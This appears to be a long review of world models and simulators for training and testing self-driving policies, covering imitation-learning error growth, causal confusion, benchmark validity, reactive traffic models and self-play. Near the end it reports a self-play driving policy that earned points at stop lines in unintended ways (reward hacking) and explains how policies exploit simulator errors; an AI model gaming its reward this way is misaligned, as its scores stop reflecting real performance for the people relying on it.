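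Meta's V-JEPA applies the idea to video. *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators and world models for robots, explains that V-JEPA learns by predicting the features of missing parts of a clip. In 2025, researchers at Meta tested it with pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as an object that vanishes while it is behind a screen. They checked whether its prediction error was higher for the impossible clip. It was, far more often than chance would produce, while models that predicted pixels did little better than chance. The hidden-object test is probably the most relevant to driving, since it resembles the cyclist behind the bus.

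The record score on Physics-IQ also partly supports LeCun's view. The system that set it used V-JEPA 2, a latent model, to judge how physically plausible generated video was. This raised the score well above any that Rädsch and colleagues measured for video generators alone. But a pixel model still generated the video, so the result favours combining the two approaches more than replacing one with the other.

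Beckmann and colleagues made a more direct comparison with the Manhattan routes. They trained two networks of the same size on random wandering, one to predict only the next move and the other to also predict its own next internal state. The second network formed a better map, since the researchers could read the correct next intersection from it 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the first. But it succeeded on detours only slightly more often, 78.5% of the time compared with 77.5%.

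Developers have begun to use abstract prediction in driving. *World Models* describes LCDrive, which alternates between proposing an action and predicting its consequences in a latent space before choosing a path, and FutureX, which runs its latent world model only when a scene is complicated enough to need it. With these designs, prediction takes little enough computation to use while planning. But a planner that performs well with them may still get the physics wrong, because rough predictions may be good enough in ordinary traffic.

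The freedom to ignore detail could also be dangerous. An encoder that drops whatever is hard to predict might drop a child running into the road along with the leaves. One alternative is to keep whatever affects the agent's success. DeepMind's MuZero predicted only the quantities it needed for planning, and it reached superhuman strength at several games. It could lose as many games as it needed to learn what mattered. A car can safely learn from failure this way only in a simulator, which then has to represent the child accurately.

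### How much physics a driving simulator needs

A driving simulator doesn't have to learn all of its physics from video. Engineers have long been able to calculate how a car moves, and the simplest version treats it as a bicycle:

x′ = v cos θ  y′ = v sin θ  θ′ = (v / L) tan δ

Here x and y are the car's position, v is its speed, θ is its heading, L is the distance between its axles and δ is the angle of the front wheels. The dash means rate of change. More detailed versions add weight, suspension and tyre grip. If a conventional model like this supplies the car's position, the world model only has to show what the cameras would see from there. Its accuracy then depends mostly on geometry, such as whether a parked van grows in the image at the right rate as the car approaches.

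Braking shows how much specifying the physics explicitly can help. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate. With the brakes fully applied, that rate is about μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, the car stops in about 14 metres on dry asphalt, where μ is around 0.7, and about 98 metres on ice, where μ is around 0.1. In a conventional model, an engineer enters the value of μ and gets the right distance. A video model working alone would have to estimate the grip from the road's appearance, and black ice can look like damp asphalt.

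The positions of other vehicles can also come from outside the video model. Wayve's GAIA-2 accepts boxes that mark where other road users should be, and Baidu's Apollo World moves them with a separate traffic model. A test that only counts collisions can stop at the first contact, so it doesn't need to simulate the physics of the rest of the crash. To find out how bad a crash would be, or whether it would cause another, engineers need a simulator that continues past that point.

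That leaves everything nobody has specified, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry, a trailer starting to sway or the bounce of the ball. The picture may also disagree with the calculated scene. When a cyclist passes behind a bus, the simulator keeps the cyclist on its list of road users. But if the video model fails to draw the cyclist coming out on the other side, the policy will hit someone its cameras never showed, and the engineers may blame the policy for the video model's error.

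The general physics benchmarks reveal little about this. Physics-IQ uses a fixed camera, whereas nearly everything in a moving car's view shifts between frames. *WorldModelBench* (2025) marks generated videos pass or fail on five physical laws, including that solid objects don't pass through each other and that things don't float. A video of a car stopping on ice in an unrealistic 14 metres could pass all five. A more useful test would compare the stopping distances of real cars, filmed braking from known speeds on dry, wet and icy tracks, with those in video generated from the same starting frames. Researchers could also film cyclists passing behind parked buses and measure how often, and how late, they reappear in the generated version.

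## Does predicting traffic tell a car what its own actions will cause?

A world model that predicts stopping distances perfectly on every surface could still be wrong about how other people will react to the car. Whether a driver in the next lane makes room depends partly on whether the car starts to move over, and recordings show that driver's response only in cases where a human chose to move over. Steering causes a related problem, because each small error changes the car's position on the road and therefore what its cameras capture next.

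### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly a policy that copies a human can do over a long task. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of situations, measured on the expert's own drives, and each time step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's expected cost J(π) can exceed the expert's cost J(π*) by as much as T²ε:

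J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If the policy makes one wrong choice in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001) at ten decisions a second, it would disagree with the human on recordings only about once every 17 minutes. But over a minute of driving (T = 600), the limit on how much worse it can do than the human is 600² × 0.0001 = 36, equivalent to 36 of the 600 steps going as badly as possible.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a policy that never recovers loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. With these numbers, the policy gets through about 94% of minutes without an error and loses, on average, half the steps in each of the remaining minutes, for an expected loss of about 18 steps per minute. If all the errors fell on the first step, each would ruin a whole minute, and the expected loss would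 be 36 steps. Doubling the length of a drive roughly quadruples the expected loss, because it doubles both the chance of an error and the average number of steps lost after one.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy first learns from the expert's drives. It then drives by itself, and the expert marks the right action for each situation it reached. Engineers add these examples to the data, train the policy again and repeat. The limit then becomes roughly

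J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

ε is the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the extra cost is at most εT = 0.06, which is 1/600 of the earlier limit. If the expert needs up to five bad steps to bring the car back into its lane, u = 5 and the limit is 0.3. But no expert can undo hitting the child beside the parked van, so in that case u can be as large as T and the limit is 36 again.

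In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the drift at junctions in photorealistic simulators. When they placed a driving model called garage at positions from a human's recorded drive, its plan left a one-metre corridor around the human's path on 2–3% of frames. When garage drove on from its own positions, the figure was 12%. Turning the car by 4° at the entrance to a junction made each of three models fail between about a fifth and a third of the turns it had otherwise passed. Correcting the plans for the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°, fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, compared with 3 when the direction of the correction was random.

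The same errors did less harm on straight roads, where the models usually steered a drifting car back on course. In one simulator, four of the seven models completed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns. In the formula, u is small on a straight road and large at a junction.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that a policy's shortfall against the expert can grow in proportion to T rather than its square, even without practice on mistakes. The policy has to use the same network at every time step, as driving policies do, and training has to penalise it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The proof also requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a network that can represent this expert exactly. Human drivers vary, and with varying experts the shortfall can again grow with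 the square of T unless their mistakes are recoverable in a similar sense. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that for actions such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, although expert data that cover a wide enough spread of situations prevent this.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A policy can also copy human actions accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical policies trained on the same drives. The first policy's input shows the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the second's leaves out the dashboard. Both predict the human's braking well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light stays off until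 the car brakes, so the car never starts braking for a pedestrian.

More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the light and the braking go together in every one of them. An experiment in which someone switched the light on by hand would separate them, because the human driver would carry on as before. Statisticians write p(A | X) for the probability of action A when they observe X, and p(A | do(X)) for its probability when they set X themselves. Here, p(braking | light on) is close to one, while p(braking | do(light on)) is no higher than usual.

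Few developers would give a policy the state of the car's brake light as input, but the car's recent movements carry much the same information. If a human driver starts to brake in one time step out of 200 and otherwise repeats the previous action, a policy that always repeats the previous action will be right 99.5% of the time but will never start to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In a related failure called inertia, a policy that receives the car's speed as input learns that stopped cars stay stopped.

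de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that shows the symptoms. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted unseen human driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better). But it averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, and needed 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3. The spread between runs was wide, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the researchers also found the pattern in simpler games. When they printed the previous action on the screen in Pong, the policy's predictions improved and its play got worse.

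The researchers trained one network that can ignore any chosen set of its inputs, then tried out different sets. They either had the network play the game or asked an expert about situations where the different versions disagreed, and kept the version that did best. This took far fewer expert answers than DAgger. But n inputs can be switched on and off in 2ⁿ ways, which is over a billion for 30 inputs. A camera image also isn't divided into items such as "brake light" to begin with.

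Researchers disagree about how much of this remains a problem. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents the garage model that Gao and colleagues later tested, and describes its three-stage training as effective against the copycat problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls all such errors "a standing hazard of imitation learning", because each version has needed its own fix and researchers have not shown that any fix works for another.

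### High scores for the wrong planners

Open-loop tests reward planners for copying the recorded driver. nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, was for years the usual open-loop test for end-to-end planners. Li and colleagues, in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), found that a planner could match the best published results using only the car's own motion, without sensing the road. Such a planner can continue the car's current movement, which is usually close to what the driver did next, but it would also drive straight into a stopped lorry.

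Another public benchmark, nuPlan, has 1,300 hours of recorded driving and scores planners in both open and closed loop. Dauner and colleagues, in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), found that the open-loop and closed-loop scores were misaligned. Learned planners were better at predicting the human's path, but in closed loop a set of rules more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned methods. The researchers then combined a rule-based planner with a learned one, and this simple hybrid beat 24 competitors to win the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

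The old rules come from a standard model of how one car follows another, and the simulated traffic in nuPlan's reactive tests uses a similar one. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, acknowledges that this similarity may have given the rules an unfair advantage. It still concludes that good rule-based planners outperformed purely learned ones, because a closed-loop drive can lead to situations missing from the training data.

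Developers have since adopted better tests, and NAVSIM is now the main one for end-to-end models. It simulates what would happen if the car followed its four-second plan, and checks for collisions and progress instead of measuring distance from the human's path. In a KE:SAI talk in September 2026, Andreas Geiger reported that NAVSIM scores correlate far better with closed-loop driving than the older open-loop scores do. But NAVSIM still starts each plan at or near a point that the human driver reached, so a model never has to deal with the results of its own earlier choices.

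Gao and colleagues showed how much this leaves out by counting the junction turns that each model completed in closed loop, using three simulators built from real recordings (AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM). The four models in the table had succeeded on 86–95% of turns in NAVSIM, where the rule for success was stricter.

| Driver | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
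|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The model with the highest NAVSIM score did worst on AlpaSim, and the one with the lowest score did best there. However, results also differ between simulators. WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns on HUGSIM, where its developers had reported results, but fewer than 10% on AlpaSim. Developers may have picked the versions of their models that happened to suit one simulator, so a closed-loop score from a single simulator deserves some suspicion too. Overall scores also deserve some suspicion, because garage tied with WA-JEPA at 0.46 on HUGSIM's main score despite passing only 51% of turns.

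In about nine out of ten failed turns, the car left the road, stalled or missed the turn without hitting another vehicle. Fail2Drive, another closed-loop test that Geiger described, pairs familiar routes with altered ones that contain new objects and events. Leading policies did much worse on the altered routes, where they failed to respond to unfamiliar obstacles and in some cases repeated avoidance manoeuvres they had memorised.

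### Seeing a merge and making one

Even a policy that steers perfectly must account for how other drivers will respond to it. Suppose a human driver wants to merge in front of another car in 100 encounters, and the other driver is already slowing down in only 50 of them.

| What the other driver is doing | Encounters | Human merges | Other driver yields after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already slowing | 50 | 45 | 45 |
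| Not slowing | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 46 |

The other driver yielded after 46 of the 50 merges. A model that learned only how often merging and yielding go together would therefore give a merging car a 92% chance of success. But the human drivers chose their moments, and 45 of their 50 merges were in front of someone who was already slowing. A car that merged in all 100 encounters would meet the two kinds of driver equally often. If drivers respond as they did in the table, all 50 of the slowing drivers would yield, but only one in five of the others, for a total of 60:

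P(yield | merge) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

P(yield | do(merge)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

The two lines differ only in the weights. A car that relied on the first line would predict 8 failed merges in every 100 attempts, but 40 would fail.

The gap closes if the model's input shows whether the other car is slowing. The model can then predict a 100% chance of yielding when the car is slowing and 20% when it isn't, and both figures are correct whether a human or the self-driving car chose to merge. A driving world model receives recent sensor readings, which would normally show a car slowing down. Its predictions will still be wrong if the human driver relied on something the sensors missed, such as a nod or a glance. The model may also have too few examples. The 20% figure comes from five merges, and one success in five is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 72%. That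 puts the success rate for forced merges between roughly 50% and 86%.

A robotaxi company's own logs are better than recordings of human drivers in one respect, because the company can store everything its software used to make a decision. A human driver may act on a cue that the recording misses, such as another driver's nod. But if the software merges only in front of slowing cars, the logs will contain few if any examples of merging in front of cars that aren't slowing. The company could collect some by having the car choose at random between two actions when both are safe.

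A model can also go wrong when it predicts other drivers' behavior from the car's whole planned path. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) presents a model for questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" It takes another vehicle's whole future path as an input and predicts B's whole path at once. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argued that such models give overconfident estimates of the car's influence on others. In recordings, a merge completed after three seconds is good evidence that the other driver had begun to brake after one second. If the planner proposes a merge, the model may therefore predict that the other driver will brake before the car has done anything that driver could notice.

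Tang and colleagues proposed treating the car's plan as an intervention, so that what the other driver does in the next second can depend on what the car has done so far but not on what it will do later. They also devised a test that measures how much the later part of a plan affects a model's earlier predictions. The effect should be zero. A world model that predicts one step at a time, using only the actions taken so far, passes this test by design, but it can still miss the nod. In their survey of traffic simulation, Rahmani and colleagues list validity under intervention among the requirements they found earlier surveys had not fully addressed.

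### The robot that freezes

The opposite mistake is to assume that other people won't react. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied robots crossing dense crowds. A typical planner of the time predicted where each person would go, then looked for a path that stayed clear of all of them. A dense enough crowd leaves no such path, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause argued that this would happen even if the robot predicted each person's path perfectly. Engineers had mostly blamed uncertain predictions, because the area a person might occupy grows with every second of the forecast. But people get through crowds because everyone gives way a little, and a forecast that ignores the robot misses the space people would make for it.

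They proposed predicting the paths of the robot and the pedestrians together, giving a lower probability to combinations of paths that come too close to each other. The robot can then plan to move towards a gap that doesn't exist yet but probably will by the time it gets there.

In the merge example, an older type of planner, which ignores the car's influence on other drivers, would expect a gap only in the 50 encounters where the other driver is already slowing. It would miss the ten drivers who yield only once the car begins to move. It would therefore put the chance of a gap at 50%, compared with 92% from the logs and a correct figure of 60%. In heavy traffic, where hardly anyone slows down without a reason, such a cautious forecast could leave a car waiting at the end of a slip road indefinitely.

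A joint prediction model can still be overconfident, because it learns from recordings in which human drivers chose when to push in. It could predict that people will nearly always make room for a car that pushes in.

### Practice in closed loop

Developers' main reply is that policies no longer learn only from recordings. When a policy drives in a simulator, the brake light comes on only when the policy brakes. If it waits for the light before braking, it hits the simulated pedestrian and gets a penalty, so training removes the false connection without anyone identifying it. The policy also encounters the situations its own errors lead to, as DAgger requires. Goff and colleagues trained Comma.ai's policy this way.

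Gao and colleagues give some of the clearest evidence that practice works. They retrained 5% of the parameters in Comma.ai's open-source lane-keeping model, which isn't designed to turn at junctions. Training on recordings raised its success rate on AlpaSim's turns from 19% to 51%. DAgger, which adds examples from the policy's own drives in the simulator, raised it to 76%. The model also improved in two simulators it hadn't trained in, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM. Without the examples from its own drives, the success rates were 9 to 15 points lower.

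Practising specific recoveries was less useful. After the researchers pushed the car off its line and taught it to return, it recovered from 23 of 27 deliberate pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained for equally long without the new data. But the training did not improve the turns that the policy drove by itself in any of the three simulators, evidently because its own errors differed somewhat from the ones the researchers had introduced.

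Other studies have found gains. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) found that the SimLingo policy got dangerously close to other vehicles much more often when it drove itself than in its training data. Further training on its own drives raised its driving score by 5.0 points on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. That benchmark resembles the training routes and uses game-engine graphics, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement on real streets. In the same talk as his NAVSIM comparison, Geiger reported that reinforcement learning in recreated dangerous scenes cut collisions by 45% for World Engine, the system behind the Shanghai road test.

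DAgger needs an expert to label what the policy should have done, and people can't label millions of situations. In a simulator, the expert is often a program with perfect information about the scene, which can bring causal confusion back. If the program brakes for a child hidden behind a van, the policy's input shows only the van, so the policy may learn to brake for vans in general or not learn to brake there at all. Geiger described a project called LEAD that restricted the expert to what the policy could observe and gave the policy more detailed directions. Infractions fell sharply.

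*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) describes two alternatives. Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a score, but engineers have to design the score by hand. The second, which the paper uses for a model that predicts vehicles' paths, lets the predictions drift and then trains the model to return to the recorded path. This requires few resources, but the recording shows how other drivers responded to the original path, not the drifted one.

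This practice depends on how the simulated traffic responds. If the simulator learned from the merge recordings that 92% of drivers yield, reinforcement learning would teach the policy to push in, which would nearly always work in the simulator but fail five times as often on the road. Closed-loop training can therefore correct the policy's confusion about its own actions, but it relies on the world model to predict what everyone else will do.

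### World models that react

Some developers are now building world models to predict those responses. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes one from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST. Earlier simulators such as NVIDIA's OmniDreams could take the movements of surrounding vehicles from a recording, with the usual drawbacks of replay. When the researchers removed this input, so that the model had to predict the movements from camera video, vehicles sometimes vanished or drove through junctions on conflicting paths.

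BirdDreams generates two videos at once. One shows the view from the car's front camera, and the other shows a simple map of the same scene from above, with vehicles as coloured boxes. Traffic is easier to predict on the map because vehicles rarely hide each other and a pixel always represents the same distance. The camera view contains things the map omits, such as traffic lights. The two networks that generate the videos exchange information throughout, so the colour of a light can inform the map and the positions of vehicles can inform the camera view.

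The map also helps control the car. Before generating the next short chunk of video, the software shifts and rotates the latest map along the car's chosen path to show how the scene would look if nothing else moved. The networks then predict how everything else moves. When given a recorded path to follow, the model had a 35% lower average position error than a comparable version of OmniDreams.

In the published examples, a car behind slows down after the simulated car cuts in, and a crossing vehicle stops when the car goes ahead. From the same image and manoeuvre, the model can produce a collision in one run and a near miss in another. In a separate test, 25 people compared pairs of clips in which the car did something different from the recording. They found the other vehicles' behaviour more realistic in BirdDreams in 57% of 375 comparisons and in a version of OmniDreams in 24%, and the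 rest were ties. They noted a missing reaction in 11% of comparisons for BirdDreams and 19% for the OmniDreams version.

This is good evidence that the reactions look natural, but not that they happen as often as they would on the road. In the merge example, a clip of a driver yielding looks equally realistic whether 60% or 92% of drivers would yield, so a viewer can't tell from one clip which rate the model has learned. BirdDreams was trained on about 670 hours of recorded driving, in which drivers chose when to cut in. It generates video in chunks, without access to the car's plans beyond the current chunk. This limits the kind of error that Tang and colleagues identified, but doesn't correct for cues that the cameras missed.

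Researchers could check whether a model's simulated drivers yield as often as real ones by generating many clips from each of several hundred real merges. They would group the merges by how the other driver was behaving beforehand, then compare the share who yield in the clips with the share who actually yielded. The sample would need many merges in front of drivers who weren't slowing, and robotaxi companies are best placed to supply those.

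### What a capable agent must have learned

Some theorists think the distinction between prediction and causal understanding may disappear in a good enough system. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The better the agent adapts, the more accurate its model must be. De Haan and colleagues had already proved, under mild assumptions, that answering questions about interventions correctly requires the correct causal graph, which shows which variables affect which.

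The 2024 theorem relies on the idea that an agent's choices reveal what it knows. If researchers change one part of the environment at a time and the agent always switches to a nearly optimal decision, they can infer from those switches how the parts affect each other. A policy that treated the brake light as a cause would fail as soon as someone changed the light by hand.

Supporters of learned driving can use this result to argue that a policy that copes with enough variety will have acquired causal knowledge, even if nobody programmed it in. Critics can reply that a policy without that knowledge must fail under some change, and that the theorem gives no reason to think recordings alone will supply it. The theorem's assumptions also limit how far it applies to driving. The agent has to do well under every change in a very large set, which no company can test. And the proof covers only decisions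 that don't affect the relevant parts of the environment, such as a diagnosis based on a scan. A merge does affect them, because the car is trying to get another driver to make room.

*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) addresses actions that do change the environment. It proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps, an observer can extract a predictive model of the environment from its choices. For merging, the observer could ask the agent to choose between having at most k drivers yield in 100 attempts and having more than k yield. A competent agent would choose the second goal when k is low and the first when k is high. Switching at around k = 60 would show that it had learned the true rate, while switching at around 92 would show that it had learned the wrong one. The estimates become more accurate as the goals get longer and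 the agent gets closer to perfect. An agent whose goals depend only on the next step may need no such model, which fits the Manhattan taxi networks that predicted legal turns almost perfectly but failed on detours.

The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, that the rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Driving doesn't meet these assumptions, because other drivers' intentions are hidden, habits differ between cities, and some crashes can't be undone. Most driving policies also pursue a narrow set of goals, mainly following a route safely and comfortably, so a car could drive well for millions of miles without being general enough for the theorem to apply.

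## Can a learned simulator be trusted to train and test a driver?

If a simulator is wrong about how people respond to a car, a policy trained in it will learn the mistake, and a test in the same simulator may not reveal it. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from developers who have trained a policy in a learned simulator and then put it in cars. One of them, Comma.ai, has described its method in detail. Its software, openpilot, steers ordinary cars and controls their speed while a driver supervises. The company believes it was the first to ship any kind of robot to customers after training it entirely in a learned simulation.

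### Training on generated video

Comma.ai's older simulator used reprojection. It took a recorded image and an estimate of the distance to each point in it, redrew the view from up to about four metres away, and filled in whatever the camera hadn't seen. Goff and colleagues note that other vehicles can't react, reflections look wrong at night, and errors in the distances leave visible flaws. Some of these flaws depended on how far the simulated camera was from the real one, so the policy could use them to work out which way to steer without learning much about the road. Real camera images don't contain these clues. Goff and colleagues limited this shortcut with a bottleneck in the policy that let through only about 700 bits of information, roughly 90 characters of plain text.

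Their learned simulator has three parts. An image compressor turns each pair of camera views into a shorter list of numbers. *openpilot 0.11* describes the 2026 version, in which the list is a twelfth as long as the original. A dynamics model with 2 billion parameters then predicts the next compressed frame from the previous ones and the car's movement. It learned from 2.5 million minutes, or nearly five years, of driving. Finally, a plan head predicts the path a human driver would take from the current position, and the policy learns to copy that path.

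The plan head learned from human driving, which contains few examples of recovering from half a metre off course. Comma.ai addresses this by giving the world model one second of video from later in the same drive, along with two seconds of past video. The model then generates up to seven seconds of driving. If engineers push the simulated car to the left and the later video shows it in the middle of its lane, the world model has to steer it back to match that video.

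The policy is not given the later video, so it must infer from the simulated images alone that the car is off course, and then copy the plan head's correction. The plan head therefore serves as the expert in DAgger, and nobody has to label the policy's mistakes by hand.

Anchoring also distorts the simulation. Goff and colleagues show clips in which a traffic light turns green to fit the later video. Each simulated drive converges on a place that a human driver reached, so the policy can practise returning to its lane but can't easily discover what happens if it brakes too late for a child hidden behind a parked van. The plan head might brake before the child is visible because the later video shows that the car has stopped, and the policy would then copy a decision that its own images don't explain.

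Goff and colleagues tested policies trained in each simulator, first in closed loop and then on the road with about 500 users. The results covered only steering. Comma.ai has since moved more of its training into the world model.

| openpilot release | Images used in training | Source of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9.0 | Reprojected recordings | Hand-coded planner |
| 0.10 (2025) | Reprojected recordings | World model |
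| 0.11 (2026) | World model | World model |

According to *openpilot 0.10*, that release also removed the hand-coded planner from the car's steering, and from its speed control in a setting called Experimental mode. Switching to generated images in the next release mainly helped with speed. Reprojection could show only small changes in speed, so earlier policies had little practice at speeding up or slowing down and didn't reliably drive at reasonable speeds on highways. In the company's test on an empty highway, the new policy settled on an appropriate speed much more confidently. Users of the pre-release version also came to prefer Experimental mode to the older cruise control.

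This is decent evidence that generated video can teach ordinary speed control. It is weaker evidence of safety, because Comma.ai's announcement gives no crash or driver intervention rates, and people who install pre-release driving software may not have typical preferences.

### Reinforcement learning in a learned simulator

A policy that copies a planner is unlikely to drive much better than the planner, whereas reinforcement learning could produce better driving than any in the recordings. Several developers tried reinforcement learning inside learned simulators in 2026.

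*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* describes an end-to-end policy trained in scenes generated from the NAVSIM recordings. Further training by reinforcement learning made the policy safer and more compliant with traffic rules while keeping its efficiency competitive. Xiaomi also used the world model to build the test scenes, though from recordings kept out of training. The policy's driving may therefore have improved more in the world model than on the road.

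*X-World 1.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own simulator, includes road tests of the resulting policy. The developer's testers noticed improvements, but the report gives no figures for them. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) noted in April that none of the world-model studies it reviewed had put a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation directly onto a physical vehicle. World Engine did drive 200 kilometres in Shanghai after such training, but its learned model generated only boxes and paths, and the images came from reconstructions of recorded streets. According to kashyap7x, the whole system took millions of GPU hours.

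Generated video also tends to deteriorate as errors build up. *HorizonDrive* (2026) reports that even leading driving world models degrade long before the minute or so needed for a useful closed-loop test. Its own model learned to recover from flawed earlier frames, which cut the Fréchet Inception Distance by 52% compared with the best similar systems. But that comparison used recordings of only about 20 seconds, and the only evidence for longer drives is example videos. *RAD-2* (2026) avoids generated images because they drift and take a lot of computation. Its simulator instead shifts an overhead map of learned features around the car.

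### Self-play in a simple world

Apple's researchers trained a driver without realistic images or any recordings of people driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a hand-built simulator in which up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share a simple map. The same network controls them all, and each receives the positions and speeds of the others nearby as numbers. Each earns points for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and loses points for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements.

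The researchers varied these points at random between road users, so some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. None of them could see anyone else's settings, so they had to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours. Zipper merges and three-point turns to get around accidents emerged without anyone programming them.

Training in Gigaflow covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. At the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, this would cost under $8,000. Gigaflow runs 360,000 times faster than real time, counting the experience of every road user. Comma.ai's world model produces 12.2 frames a second on one processor and uses five frames for each second of driving, so eight processors would run it about 20 times faster than real time. Gigaflow is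 faster mostly because it doesn't have to draw anything.

The policy beat the best previous results on three benchmarks, including nuPlan, without training on any of them. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and the researchers attributed all of them to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or the behaviour of other road users. On another benchmark, based on Waymo's recordings, they judged only five of 187 collisions avoidable and the policy's fault. The researchers made these judgements themselves, but they published videos of every case.

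In the Gigaflow simulator, with every driver set to prioritise safety, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That figure isn't comparable with the American average of about 829,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes. The simulated drivers all ran the same policy with the same cautious settings, and the simulation didn't test perception, such as detecting a pedestrian in the rain.

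Gigaflow suggests that a policy can learn a lot about negotiating traffic from practice alone, without a model that predicts video, but it may not learn local habits this way. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that maximises its score may behave in ways that people can't anticipate. The problem appeared in a later project to put a self-play policy on the road in Tartu, Estonia. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the project's policies performed worse than Gigaflow's on two benchmarks, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also earned points at traffic-light stop lines in ways the designers hadn't intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

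Gigaflow also leaves out perception, which a real car needs. *DriveZero* (2026) first trains a driver by reinforcement learning in up to 196,608 simple worlds at once, using exact descriptions of each scene. It then adds perception by transferring the driver's behaviour to a policy that sees only camera images. A learned video simulator might be most useful in this second stage, since the first doesn't need one.

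### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for finding the simulator's mistakes as readily as for driving well. In the merge example from the previous section, a simulator trained on recordings would show other drivers yielding to 92% of merges, when only 60% would yield if the car merged every time. Suppose a successful merge earns 1 point, a failed one costs 4, and waiting earns nothing. The average score for always merging is then

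in the simulator: 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 4 = 0.60

on the road: 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 4 = −1.00

Training would therefore teach the policy to merge, although waiting is better on the road. A simulator that showed 75% of drivers yielding would also be wrong, but always merging would score −0.25 in it, so the policy would correctly learn to wait. In this example, a modest error does harm only if it changes which policy scores higher.

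*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds a theory on this idea. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_model(A) > J_model(B) but J_road(B) > J_road(A)

where J is a policy's average total score. The paper proves that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that change their behaviour over time, an imperfect model is always exploitable, apart from two special cases. In one, the model ranks all policies exactly as the road does. In the other, the model or the road gives every policy the same score. Restricting the choice to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. But the theorem doesn't show that training will find a harmful pair of policies, or that the loss will be large.

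The paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead a policy can plan before the loss from such reversals might exceed a chosen amount. A limit is needed because longer drives are more likely to contain a simulator error. If a simulator goes wrong in one step out of 1,000 and takes ten steps a second, about 4% of four-second drives contain an error, compared with 18% of 20-second drives and 45% of one-minute drives. But short drives can't teach a policy about consequences that take a minute to appear.

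Other remedies try to reduce the simulator's errors. Recordings contain too little bad driving, so *ReSim* adds 88,000 clips from a hand-built simulator, some of them from a car with randomly chosen steering and speed. These clips reduced the gap between the requested and generated paths on Waymo recordings from 1.18 to 0.86, even though the requested paths were ordinary human ones. In a separate comparison of dangerous manoeuvres, people judged *ReSim* more realistic than its rivals and better at following the requested path.

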